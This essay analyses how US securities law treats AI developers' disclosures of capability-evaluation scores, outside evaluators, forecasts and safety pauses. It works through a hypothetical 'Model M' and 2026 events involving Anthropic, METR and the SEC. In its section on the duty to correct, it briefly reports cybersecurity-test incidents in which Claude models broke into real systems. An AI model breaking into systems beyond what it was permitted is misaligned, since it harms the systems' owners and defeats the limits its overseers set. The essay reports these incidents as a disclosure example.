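| "We concluded that Model M can score 74%, after considering an outside report among other evidence." | Probably not |
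| "Outside evaluators test our models before release." | No |

With the third sentence, investors still learn the score and can sue the company if it is wrong, but they lose the evaluator as a defendant, and the directors and underwriters lose their easier defense. The developer can't use this wording to soften the result. If the evaluator concluded that Model M had crossed its threshold, writing "we considered an outside report and believe Model M did not cross the threshold" would raise the same *Omnicare* problem as hiding the head of testing's view.

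### The credit-rating agencies' refusal in 2010

The best-known case of experts withholding consent involves credit ratings. From 1982, Rule 436(g) exempted ratings by officially recognized agencies, such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's, from expert liability. After many highly rated mortgage securities failed in the financial crisis, the SEC asked the public in October 2009 whether to end the exemption.

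The Massachusetts office counted eleven published comment letters. Five came from the agencies' employees and consultants, who opposed the change. Two lawyers writing for Moody's warned that agencies might be unable to prepare ratings if they had to prove in court that they had taken due care. Four letters, from investor groups and a think tank, supported the change. Congress then voided the exemption in the Dodd-Frank Act, effective 22 July 2010, the day after President Obama signed the act.

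The agencies kept rating bonds but would not let issuers put the ratings in a prospectus. According to Morgan Lewis (2010), Fitch argued that ratings "embody assumptions and predictions about future events" that nobody can verify as facts. This mattered most for asset-backed securities, bonds repaid from a pool of loans. An SEC regulation required their prospectuses to disclose any rating on which the sale depended, and issuers needed the agency's consent to do so.

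Ford Motor Credit had to halt a planned sale of $1.082 billion of bonds backed by car loans. Marketplace (2010) reported that a $1.4 trillion market had essentially shut down. The same day, *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market* (Cross, 2010) announced that SEC staff would let issuers omit ratings for six months. The staff did this by telling Ford in a no-action letter that they would not recommend enforcement. Ford then went ahead with the sale, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*.

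In November the agencies were still refusing, and the SEC's *Response of the Office of Chief Counsel* (2010) extended the relief indefinitely. More than eleven years later, in its *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022), Americans for Financial Reform was still asking the SEC to withdraw the relief.

The Massachusetts office said the freeze lasted one day, and a corporate treasurer told Treasury & Risk (2010) it lasted "a day or two". Cross noted that few issuers were in the market then. Massachusetts objected to the relief because a no-action letter doesn't change the law or block private suits. It wanted the SEC to let the agencies set a price for their new liability. Because the relief came almost at once, nobody found out what that price would have been, or whether the agencies would have held out for long without the relief.

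Companies kept issuing ordinary corporate bonds because no rule required the prospectuses to include ratings. Today, no rule requires AI developers to include outside evaluations either, so if METR refused consent, a developer could leave out METR's name and sell its shares on schedule. If a rule did require an outside evaluation in the prospectus, evaluators could hold up an offering by refusing consent, and the SEC would come under pressure to waive the rule, as it did for Ford.

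Small evaluators have more reason to refuse than the rating agencies had. Moody's and Standard & Poor's were large, profitable businesses that could have raised their fees to cover lawsuits. A nonprofit with little insurance can't pay even a modest share of a multibillion-dollar claim, and the legal fees could bankrupt it even if it won.

The comparison is weaker in two respects. A rating predicts whether a borrower will repay over several years, whereas a test score describes something that has already happened. Fitch's argument would not help an evaluator that reported 74% when its logs showed 79%, though it would fit a judgment that a model is unlikely to enable a catastrophe. And the rating agencies were defending an exemption they had held for 28 years, while evaluators have never had one. (A later section considers whether they should.)

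People have also overestimated the threat from Section 11 before. The Massachusetts letter quotes a leading securities law treatise, which says the provision was once expected to stifle legitimate financing but then produced no substantial recovery for 30 years.

### Engineers who do sign

Mining and petroleum engineers regularly accept the responsibility that the rating agencies refused, even though they too estimate what nobody can see directly. Under subpart 1300 of Regulation S-K, a mining company must base its disclosures of mineral resources and reserves on the work of a "qualified person" and, for important properties, file that person's technical report summary. An oil company doesn't have to hire an outside engineer, but if it tells investors that one prepared or audited its reserve estimates, it must file the engineer's report.

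| | Minerals | Oil and gas | AI evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can sign | A member of a recognized professional body with at least five years' relevant experience | Usually a petroleum engineering firm; the report or filing gives its qualifications | Anyone |
| Shared definitions | Three classes of resources and two of reserves, ranked by confidence | "Proved" means reasonable certainty, or at least a 90% probability | Each developer writes its own thresholds |
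| What the report covers | Data, methods, assumptions and risks | The share of reserves reviewed, methods, assumptions and uncertainties | Whatever the tester and developer agree |
| Limits on responsibility | Can leave some legal, economic and environmental matters to the company | Can state what the engineer did and did not verify | Contract terms, which don't bind investors |

The definitions are probably the main reason this is workable. Reserve auditors commonly accept a company's total if it is within 10% of their own estimate, so an engineer can be somewhat wrong about how much oil is in the ground without having done the work badly. AI evaluators have no agreed tolerance, and a court would have to decide for itself how much elicitation was enough.

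Mining rules also limit what the expert is liable for. A qualified person can rely on the company for matters outside their expertise, such as market forecasts and legal title, and Rule 436(h) excludes the description of those matters from the expert's part of the registration statement. A consulting firm can sign in place of the employee who did the work, which puts the liability on the firm. Similar rules for AI would let a biologist vouch for a virology test without vouching for the developer's security or revenue forecast.

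Engineering firms commonly carry professional liability insurance, and their contracts often cap what the client can claim from them. Neither stops investors from suing, but insurance helps a firm survive the suit. Insurers can compare decades of estimates with what mines and wells later produced. AI evaluations are harder to insure because they have no comparable record and because one flawed method could affect the results for many models at once.

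Under the mining rules, a qualified person can be the mining company's own employee if the company discloses the relationship. The rules therefore do not depend on the qualified person being independent.

### The auditors under the White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December but set no date for them to finish. Each company has until 31 January to put its own minimum standards for safety controls in place, so an auditor could start work a month before there are standards to audit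 against.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is fair. Desai's examples include a firm that helped design the controls it later reviews and a narrow audit that customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

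Mark Zuckerberg said in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) that the auditors will report to the companies' boards, which have agreed to review the reports independently. The arrangement doesn't require companies to publish the reports or put them in a filing, but a company may want to mention a favorable one. If Meta's annual report stated that a named auditor had found its safety controls effective, and Meta then sold bonds on Form S-3, it would probably need that auditor's consent. Accounting firms routinely provide such consents for their opinions on financial statements.

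A safety auditor would be wise to hesitate before letting a company quote its findings in a prospectus. Accountants' existing reports on security controls, known as SOC 2 reports, normally restrict who may rely on them, and a prospectus is public. The most likely result is that companies will write something like "we have engaged an independent auditor", which needs no consent and reveals almost nothing about the models. Investors should also not read an opinion on controls as a finding about capabilities, because a developer's procedures for handling a score of 74% could work perfectly while the model remained dangerous.

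### What current access terms would support

A tester that accepted expert liability would have to show that it had investigated reasonably, and many testers haven't had the time or access to do that. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside testers often see only a model's outputs and receive information about it that they can't verify. The paper proposes three levels of access, the highest of which includes the model's internals and comprehensive information about it. A tester would want access close to that level before vouching for a model's limits in a prospectus.

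Anthropic's newer arrangement with METR goes much further than a week of testing. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team and wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially. Six METR employees have company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов's Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) adds that Anthropic can't veto publication. The company can require redactions in set categories, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR can comment publicly on whether they were justified.

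The redactions can still be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. If investors sued METR over those conclusions, it would need the removed evidence to defend itself. A court could keep the material confidential, but METR's team works with Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, so METR would have to arrange continued access to the records in advance.

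The financial independence that Anthropic asks for also conflicts with the solution Massachusetts proposed for the rating agencies, because an evaluator that charged enough to cover a multibillion-dollar liability would depend heavily on the developer's fees. Accenture, which Anthropic also uses as an evaluator, could pay a large claim more easily than METR, but it has more assets for investors to pursue.

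An evaluator that refuses consent is still subject to securities law. Rule 10b-5 can cover its own published reports, though an honest mistake doesn't meet the rule's scienter requirement. Under *Janus v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the evaluator is generally not the "maker" of a statement if the developer controls the wording. Its staff also have to avoid insider trading, because they may know a material test result weeks before it becomes public.

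An evaluator that does consent can reduce its risk by keeping the quoted statement narrow. It can use its own logs to prove a statement such as "On 3 March we ran this biology task on this version of Model M, with the tools listed here, and it scored 74%." The
statement "Model M does not pose a serious biological risk" also depends on safeguards, users and future misuse, and a small evaluator would have little reason to consent to its use in a prospectus.

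## What the safe harbor for forward-looking statements protects

Investors want to know what a developer expects of its next model and what it will do if that model turns out to be dangerous. Unlike a reported test score, which can be checked against a log, these statements cannot be verified when the company makes them. In 1995 Congress worried that companies were withholding useful forecasts because any missed forecast could bring a lawsuit, so it created a safe harbor that blocks many private suits over forecasts and plans.

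Congress put nearly identical safe harbors into both main securities acts. *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* (15 U.S.C. 77z-2) applies to claims under the 1933 act, such as those under Section 11. A parallel section (15 U.S.C. 78u-5) applies to claims under the 1934 act, including those under Rule 10b-5.

### How the statute works

The safe harbor covers a company only if it already has to file reports with the SEC, so OpenAI gets no protection while it is private. It also covers such a company's officers, directors and employees when they speak for the company, its underwriters when they pass on information it gave them, and any outside reviewer it has retained to speak on its behalf. METR probably doesn't qualify as such a reviewer, because it publishes its findings in its own name.

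The statement must also be forward-looking. The statute lists projections of revenue and other financial items, management's plans and objectives for future operations (including plans for products), statements of future economic performance, and the assumptions behind any of these. The SEC can add to the list.

A promise to hold back a dangerous model is clearly a plan for a product. But a bare prediction that the next model will be able to design a pathogen is not a financial projection, and not really a plan either. A developer could bring the prediction within the list by making it an assumption behind a financial forecast, such as "We expect slower revenue growth next year because our next model will probably need new biology safeguards." Courts have often treated predictions that a regulator will approve a drug as forward-looking, so they might treat capability forecasts the same way,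 but investors could still argue from the list's wording that a bare capability prediction falls outside it.

If the statement qualifies, the company needs only one of two protections:

- **Cautionary language.** The company identified the statement as forward-looking and accompanied it with "meaningful" warnings about important factors that could make the actual result materially different.
- **No proof of actual knowledge.** The investor cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. If the speaker is a company, the investor must prove that an executive officer made or approved the statement with that knowledge.

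The second protection is broad. Suppose the head of testing at Model M's developer writes in a system card, "We expect our next model to stay below 70%", although an early version has already scored 80%. If the head of testing is not an executive officer, and no executive officer approved the sentence, the developer has a good defense against a private fraud claim over that forecast, even if the chief executive was reckless.

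The first protection can end a case sooner. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a complaint must consider the warnings the company cites, as long as nobody seriously disputes what they were. A company with good warnings may therefore win before investors see any internal documents.

### Where the safe harbor does not apply

The safe harbor protects only against private suits. The SEC could still bring a case over a careless forecast of Model M's capabilities, and prosecutors could bring one over a deliberate lie.

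The safe harbor also excludes forecasts in financial statements prepared under generally accepted accounting principles, in tender offers and in initial public offerings. A company loses the safe harbor for three years if a court or the SEC finds that it violated the antifraud rules or orders it to stop violating them, unless the SEC grants a waiver. Without one, such a finding or order over a single misreported score would expose all the developer's forecasts about its business in the next three years to ordinary fraud claims.

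The safe harbor's exclusion for initial public offerings matters most here. Anthropic described its October filing as a registration statement for "an initial public offering" on the cover, so the statute does not protect any forecast in it. Forecasts in SpaceX's registration statement are also unprotected for this reason.

The SEC can lift this exclusion by rule, but it does not appear to have proposed doing so in 2026. According to Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposed Reforms to Registered Offerings and Filer Status Framework* (2026), the SEC's May proposal would expand other safe harbors, Rules 163A, 168 and 169, so that companies could communicate more freely around the time of an offering. Those rules deal with "gun-jumping", or promoting shares before the law allows it, and don't protect a company whose forecast misleads investors.

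Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026) reported that SEC chairman Atkins would welcome reform of the gun-jumping rules, which the SEC has not updated in more than 20 years. If the SEC relaxes them without changing the safe harbor's exclusion of IPOs, a developer going public could make more forecasts about its models but would have no statutory protection for them.

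Another part of the May proposal would indirectly help newly listed developers. It would let companies use Form S-3, the short form for later share sales, immediately after their first SEC registration, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The SEC’s Proposal on Registered Offering Reform*. Anthropic could then sell more shares quickly, and the safe harbor could cover forecasts made in that sale because it would not be the company's first. Dunshee (2026), writing for the law firm Cooley in June, listed the change as a proposal, with comments due by 27 July.

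### Two older protections for first offerings

Before 1995, judges had developed a defense called "bespeaks caution", under which a forecast does not mislead a reasonable investor if specific warnings beside it make the risk plain. The defense covers initial public offerings, and a company can also raise it against the SEC because it concerns whether a statement is materially misleading.

The best-known example is *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* (3d Cir. 1993). A partnership sold $675 million of bonds to finance the Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. In the prospectus, the partnership said it believed the casino would earn enough to repay its debts, but warned that the casino had no operating history and might not earn enough. The court upheld the dismissal of the investors' claims. It stressed that the warnings addressed this particular prediction and that a vague statement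 about risk would not have been enough.

*Iowa Public Employees' Retirement System v. MF Global* (2d Cir. 2010) is more relevant to AI safeguards. MF Global, a commodities broker, described its risk-management system in the prospectus for its initial public offering. Seven months later, one of its traders lost $141 million on wheat futures. Investors alleged that the company had turned off some of its trading controls. The Second Circuit revived their suit and held that warnings cannot cure a misstatement about a present fact, including one about a company's existing controls. A developer that tells investors its biology filters will limit misuse could therefore face liability if the filters are off, even if it also warned that misuse might occur.

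The SEC's Rule 175, which dates from 1979, provides some further protection. Unlike the 1995 statute, it can apply to a first registration statement and in cases brought by the SEC. It protects a projection or plan unless the other side shows that the company lacked a reasonable basis for it or did not disclose it in good faith. *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a guide by the law firm Venable, warns that these defenses "are not always interchangeable". For example, a developer that made a forecast without looking at its own test results might escape a private suit under the 1995 statute because its executives did not know the forecast was false, but it would struggle under Rule 175 because the forecast had no reasonable basis.

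### Sorting statements about evaluations

Apart from the score, the statements in this table could come from almost any frontier developer.

| Statement | Does the 1995 safe harbor cover it after the company has listed? | Would warnings help in a first offering? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Model M scored 62%." | No, because it reports a past result | No |
| "Model M does not cross our threshold." | No, because it describes the present; *Omnicare* applies if it is an opinion | Only by showing readers how uncertain the opinion is |
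| "We expect the next model to cross it within six months." | Probably, and more clearly if the company ties it to a plan or financial forecast | Yes, if they are specific |
| "We will pause if it does." | Yes, because it is a plan | Yes, unless the company has no real intention of pausing |
| "Our safeguards will be adequate." | The prediction, yes; any claim about safeguards that exist today, no | For the prediction only |

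The last statement is mixed because it combines a forecast with an implied claim about the present. The Ninth Circuit has treated such statements somewhat differently in two cases.

*In re Quality Systems* (9th Cir. 2017) involved a company that sold software to doctors and dentists. Its executives forecast strong growth in revenue and earnings, and supported the forecasts by saying that the company's sales pipeline was healthy. Investors alleged that the executives had internal reports showing that sales were already weakening. The court held that the safe harbor did not cover the statements about the pipeline, even though they accompanied forecasts. It added that when a company supports a forecast with a false statement of fact, hardly any warning will be adequate unless the company admits that the statement is false.

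In *Wochos v. Tesla* (9th Cir. 2021), the court held that the safe harbor protected Tesla's 2017 statement that it was "on track" to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year. Tesla reached that rate about six months late. The investors argued that "on track" described the state of Tesla's factory, which they said was far behind. The court rejected this argument because anyone who announces a goal implies that it looks achievable, and if that implication counted as a present fact, the safe harbor would protect almost nothing. A company loses protection only when it makes a concrete claim about current or past circumstances that goes beyond the goal and its assumptions.

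Under these rulings, "we are on track to have adequate safeguards by March" is probably forward-looking as a whole, but "our safeguards will be adequate, because they blocked 99% of attacks in testing" is not, because it also reports a past result. If the real figure was 80%, investors could sue over the 99% claim, and the developer's warnings would probably not protect the prediction either.

A forecast about a threshold can also mislead readers about the present. "We expect the next model to cross the threshold within six months" implies that the model has not crossed it yet. *Tesla* suggests that a court might treat that implication as part of the forecast. But if an early version crossed the threshold last week and the chief executive knew, the forecast would be misleading and the second protection would not apply, so the developer would need its warnings to be good enough to protect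 it.

### Which warnings are meaningful

Courts expect a company's warnings to fit the forecast and the risks at the time, but the company does not have to predict the exact event that makes the forecast wrong.

Baxter, a maker of medical products, forecast in late 2001 that its revenue would grow by more than 10% the next year. In July 2002 it reported disappointing results, and its shares fell from about $43 to $32. Baxter had warned about general matters such as competition and regulation. Investors blamed more specific problems, saying that Baxter had closed plants that made its low-cost dialysis products and that a sterility failure had forced it to destroy several batches of another product.

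In *Asher v. Baxter* (7th Cir. 2004), the court let the suit continue because it could not tell from the complaint whether Baxter had warned about the main risks it faced when it made its forecast. It also noted that the warnings had stayed the same while the risks changed. The decision alarmed companies because investors could now obtain internal documents through discovery even when a forecast came with a page of warnings. A lawyer at Paul Weiss reviewed the later cases a few years later and found that "fears of the safe harbor's demise have not been realized".

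In *Slayton v. American Express* (2d Cir. 2010), the court held that a forecast is protected if it comes with an adequate warning or if investors fail to show that the speaker actually knew it was false. American Express lost $182 million on high-yield bonds in the first quarter of 2001, then told investors in May that it expected losses for the rest of the year to be "substantially lower". In July it announced a further charge of $826 million. The court found the company's warning about the high-yield market too vague, partly because the company had not changed it after learning that the problem was getting worse. But the forecast was still protected because the investors had not adequately alleged that anyone actually knew it was false.

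If either protection is enough, a company with excellent warnings could make a forecast that its chief executive knows is false, and investors could not recover. The *Slayton* court was uneasy about this result and suggested that Congress might clarify whether a warning can be meaningful if it omits a major risk the company knew about.

*In re Harman* (D.C. Cir. 2015) closes part of the gap. Investors alleged that Harman, which made car audio and navigation systems, expressed optimism about its portable navigation devices while unsold, outdated stock was piling up in Europe. The court held that a warning is not meaningful if it describes an existing problem as a mere possibility. The Ninth Circuit applied much the same reasoning to Alphabet's risk factors.

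The following examples show how a weak warning and a good one could differ for a developer that forecasts, "We expect to release our next model in March."

- "Safety testing could delay future models."
- "An early version scored 68% on our biology test, and our threshold is 70%. Further training usually raises this score. If the model crosses the threshold, we will add safeguards, which delayed our last model by seven weeks."

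The second warning contains a measurement and a record of what happened last time, and the safe harbor doesn't cover either if it is wrong. A developer that wants the strongest protection for its forecast may therefore have to disclose facts that the safe harbor doesn't protect.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic's shares had been trading for eleven days, after what *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) called the largest initial public offering on record.

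*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on the delay from Amodei's essay. The passage mixes plans with statements of fact. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei added a conditional promise.

| What Amodei told readers | What kind of statement is it? | Can the safe harbor cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time | Past fact | No |
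| Pretraining will start in January, after a delay of at least six weeks | Plan | Yes |
| The main purpose of the delay is to improve security and alignment | Existing reason for a decision | Probably not |
| No safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, caused the delay | Past fact | No |
| Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely | Conditional plan | Yes |

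To rely on the safe harbor for the plans, Anthropic would have to show that Amodei did not state them "in connection with" its initial public offering. The statute does not define how long that connection lasts. Trading had begun, but dealers generally have to keep giving buyers the prospectus for 25 days after an offering like this one, so an investor could argue that the offering period was still running. I think Anthropic would have the stronger argument under the phrase's ordinary meaning if the essay did nothing to sell the newly issued shares.

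Companies usually mark their forecasts with a legend, a paragraph that labels them as forward-looking and refers readers to the risk factors. Neither the opening of Amodei's essay nor the passage on the delay has one. The first protection requires warnings to accompany the statement, and courts often treat this as met when a press release refers to warnings in an SEC filing. Without such a reference, the long list of risks in Anthropic's S-1 would be of little use. Even with one, the list might not help much. Nolan notes that the listed risks range from human extinction to Amodei's own reputation, and investors can't tell from a warning about extinction whether a training run will start in January.

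A forward-looking-statement legend would protect even less of a system card, because most of a card reports tests the developer has already run. The legend could protect a sentence about the next model's likely capabilities, but not the test scores.

Anthropic would still have the second protection. If pretraining started in March, an investor would have to prove that Amodei knew in November that the January date was false or misleading, and the late start alone would not prove that.

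The stated reason for the delay is easier to challenge. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked, without offering evidence, whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. If so, the misleading part would be Amodei's account of why Anthropic had acted, and calling the January date a plan would not protect that account.

The announcement also shows how quickly a plan can change. In October, Mowshowitz read the S-1 as saying that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and that pacing had to be industry-wide. A month later, Anthropic delayed a model on its own. That doesn't make the earlier statement false, because a plan only has to be genuine when the company announces it. But if Anthropic decided on the delay before 18 November, when the registration statement took effect, investors could argue under Section 11 that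 the prospectus should have mentioned it. In the passage on the delay, Amodei wrote only that Anthropic had decided "recently". Investors would also have to show that a six-week delay was material.

### Why a developer may prefer to predict

Suppose Model M's developer has been public for two years. In its 10-K, it can report a biology score or say that it expects its next model to remain below the threshold. If the score is wrong, investors can win by proving that the developer was reckless, for instance because its executives ignored signs that the test was broken. Recklessness isn't enough for a wrong forecast. Investors must prove that an executive officer actually knew the forecast was false or misleading, and even then good warnings may defeat their claim.

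The forecast is therefore the safer sentence, although the score is usually more informative. The rule on executive officers makes this worse. A chief executive who reads draft test results every week can acquire the knowledge that defeats the second protection, while one who waits for a summary may not. (Disclosure controls push the other way, because they should bring the result to management.)

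A developer can't use a forecast to disguise a result it already has. If Model M has already scored 74%, "we expect to reach 70% next year" is misleading, and an executive who knows the score has actual knowledge of that. Forecasting offers the greatest advantage when the developer has not yet run the test or its executives don't know the result. It offers the least in an initial public offering, where only the two older protections apply.

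Congress protected forecasts in the 1995 safe harbor because they are uncertain, whereas a company can normally check a past fact before publishing it. A capability score has features of both. The developer can verify that a model scored 62% in a particular run, but better elicitation next month may show that the model can do far more. The score would then have understated what the model can do. That is an honest mistake much like a missed sales forecast, but the safe harbor protects only the forecast.

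## When a later result forces a correction or an update

The 62% for Model M may be its developer's best figure on the day it files but a poor guide to the model a month later. Whether the developer must tell investors about a later result of 74% depends mostly on why the number changed. Courts recognize a duty to correct a statement that was wrong when the company made it, even if nobody knew that at the time. Some also recognize a duty to update a statement that was right at first but has since become misleading. *The Duties to Correct and Update*, by the lawyers Mendelsohn and Brush, describes the law on these duties as "a web of conflicting case law and principles".

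### Correcting a statement that was wrong from the start

The engine maker Cummins redesigned its diesel engines in 1988 to meet new emissions standards. In April 1989 it announced that the new engines "were coming down on their cost curves". A shareholder alleged that the board already knew about design faults, and that Cummins had paid over 50% more in warranty claims in each of the first four months of 1989 than in the same months of the two previous years.

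In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine Company Inc*, Judge Kanne (1995) of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, explained that the duty to correct applies when a company makes a statement about the past or present that it believes is true, but later information shows that it was untrue when made. The company must then correct it "within a reasonable time". The court let the shareholder continue on this theory because "cost curves" might have included warranty costs.

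*Stransky* doesn't define a reasonable time. In *Higginbotham v. Baxter* (2007), the same court held that managers who hear of a possible error may investigate before announcing anything. A developer that finds a bug in its grading software therefore doesn't have to tell the market the next day, but it would struggle to defend months of rechecking while it sold shares.

In 2026, before it listed its shares, Anthropic had to revise its account of incidents during cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it described three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed some transcripts, which the company identified in August while collecting material for METR. Those transcripts revealed a fourth incident, from January.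 Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, found no other incidents as severe, and described the fourth on 9 September.

The fourth break-in had already happened when Anthropic described the first three. If a listed company had told investors that "there were three incidents", the statement would have been false when made, and the company would have a duty to correct it if the error was material. The statement "our scan of 141,000 transcripts found three" would still be true in September, but the company could not safely repeat it without mentioning the fourth.

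### Updating a statement that was right when made

*Stransky* rejected a duty to update. Rule 10b-5 requires courts to judge statements "in the light of the circumstances under which they were made", and Judge Kanne read those words as ruling out liability based on later events. A company could still be liable for a forecast it made in bad faith or without a reasonable basis.

The Seventh Circuit went further in a case about Abbott Laboratories, whose diagnostics division had failed FDA inspections for years. Abbott filed its 10-K on 9 March 1999. Eight days later the FDA sent a letter threatening severe consequences, and in November Abbott agreed to pay $100 million and withdraw 125 products until it improved its quality control. Investors argued that Abbott should have corrected the 10-K.

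In *Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories*, Judge Easterbrook (2001) wrote, "We do not have a system of continuous disclosure." A company normally updates its annual and quarterly reports on the next filing date, not whenever something material happens. Abbott would have had to correct its 1998 income if it had misreported the figure, but not a forecast of early 1999 income that it later missed. Easterbrook noted that reformers had proposed continuous disclosure in 1978 and 1996 without success, and thought that judges had no authority to introduce it through a fraud rule.

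The case for a duty to update is that investors go on relying on a statement after the company knows it no longer holds. Three other appeals courts have accepted narrow versions:

- **First Circuit.** *Backman v. Polaroid* (1990) concerned Polaroid's unsuccessful instant movie system. The court ruled for Polaroid, but added that a statement may need further disclosure if it clearly looks to the future, investors can be expected to rely on it, and circumstances change.
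- **Second Circuit.** Time Warner had over $10 billion of debt and announced that it was looking for partners to invest in the company. It then considered selling new shares on terms that would dilute existing shareholders. *In re Time Warner* (1993) held that a company that announces a goal and a way of reaching it may have to disclose an alternative once it is seriously considering one.
- **Third Circuit.** *In re Burlington Coat Factory* (1997) found no duty to update an ordinary earnings forecast. It left room for a duty when a company's earlier statement implies that it will tell investors about a fundamental change, such as a takeover.

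The Third Circuit found such a duty plausible later in 1997, in *Weiner v. Quaker Oats*. Quaker had published a guideline for its debt, in the upper 60s as a percentage of total capital. It then negotiated to buy the drinks company Snapple, which would push the figure to about 80%. Judge Pollak described the issue as whether a company has a duty to "update, or at least not to repeat", particular projections. The court let investors sue because they could reasonably have expected Quaker to tell them if the guideline changed.

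A capability threshold is more like Quaker's guideline than an earnings forecast. If Model M's developer tells investors that it holds back any model scoring above 70%, and then decides to release one that scores 74%, it no longer has the policy it described. *Time Warner* would be relevant earlier, when the developer began seriously considering the release.

Venable's *Duty to Update Previously Disclosed Information* notes that federal securities law contains no specific duty to update, though some courts have found one. The 1995 safe harbor doesn't create one. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have settled the question, so a cautious developer there would plan for the narrow duty.

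### A wrong figure and a better technique

Suppose Model M's 62% came from a run in which the grading software marked some correct answers wrong. Someone fixes the software, regrades the same answers and gets 74%. The figure the developer reported was false, so the developer has to correct it if the difference is material.

If the grading was right but the developer later invents a prompting method that raises the score to 74%, the developer has nothing to correct, because the model did score 62% in the first run. The Seventh Circuit would not require an update either.

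The distinction is harder to draw if the developer reported an ability instead of a score. "Model M cannot score above 70%" is a claim about the model, whose parameters may be the same in both runs. The better prompt brought out something the model could already do, so an investor could argue that the claim was false from the start. The developer would answer that readers understand such claims as limited to the methods available at the time. This answer is fairly good if the developer mentioned those limits and weak if it wrote only "cannot".

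If the developer trained the model further between the runs, the 74% result comes from a changed model and is weak evidence of whether the old claim was true. Version numbers in the evaluation log would therefore matter in court. Testing the old version with the new method would also matter, because it could separate the effect of training from the effect of prompting.

### The dates that matter

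A registration statement has to be accurate when it takes effect, but the company can amend it until then. Anthropic warned on the cover of its October filing that the preliminary prospectus "is not complete and may be changed". It then had 23 days, until the effective date of 18 November, to add any new result, such as its judgment on Mythos 5.2.

Liability under Section 12(a)(2) depends on what buyers had been told when they committed to buy. In an initial public offering, they usually commit on the evening the company sets the price. Anthropic expected to complete its sale on 20 November, two days after setting the price, subject to customary conditions. A bad test result arriving on the 19th would not have made the sales on the 18th misleading. But underwriting contracts usually require the company to confirm at closing that the prospectus is still accurate, so the banks might have been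 able to refuse to complete the deal.

A prospectus also has to be accurate for as long as sellers use it. In Anthropic's offering, dealers must provide one for 25 days, until about 13 December. A developer that gets a material result during that period would normally publish a supplement.

After that, the next deadline is usually a 10-Q or 10-K. (*Gallagher* predates the SEC's 2005 rule that a 10-Q must include material changes to the risk factors.) Anthropic's first 10-K is probably due at the end of March 2027, because it registered as a "non-accelerated filer", which has 90 days to file after its financial year ends. Form 8-K has an item for telling investors not to rely on old financial statements, but no equivalent for old evaluation results.

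Stock exchange rules are stricter. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, requires companies to disclose material information promptly except in unusual circumstances. Investors generally can't sue over a breach, so enforcement depends on Nasdaq.

#### Half-yearly reporting

The gaps between reports may get longer. On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three 10-Qs with one half-yearly report on a new Form 10-S, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). Companies would choose once a year and could not switch mid-year, the law firm Fenwick explains. Skadden's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026) puts the deadline for large companies at 40 days after the first half ends.

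For a large company whose fiscal year matches the calendar year, the longest wait between deadlines is now 112 days, from 9 November to 1 March. Under the proposal it would be 204 days, from 9 August to 1 March. A company could still publish results voluntarily in between.

As of 8 August, 99.5% of more than 170,000 original comment letters opposed the proposal, according to a tracker by the accounting professor Tzachi Zach cited in MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. Persson (2026) warned in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back* that more options could make reporting less standardized. The SEC does not appear to have adopted the rule by early December.

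### Model M on a timeline

Suppose the developer reports the 62% figure in a registration statement that takes effect on 2 June, and sells its shares that evening. It repeats the figure in a 10-K the following 1 March. For the table, suppose also that the difference between 62% and 74% is material.

| When the developer gets the 74% | A new technique raised the score | The 62% was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
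| 26 May, a week before the registration statement takes effect | The developer must add the 74% or face Section 11 claims for a half-truth | It must replace the 62% or face Section 11 claims for a false statement |
| 9 June, a week after | No Section 11 claim; the developer should supplement the prospectus while dealers are using it | Section 11 already applies, because the figure was false on 2 June; the developer must also correct it |
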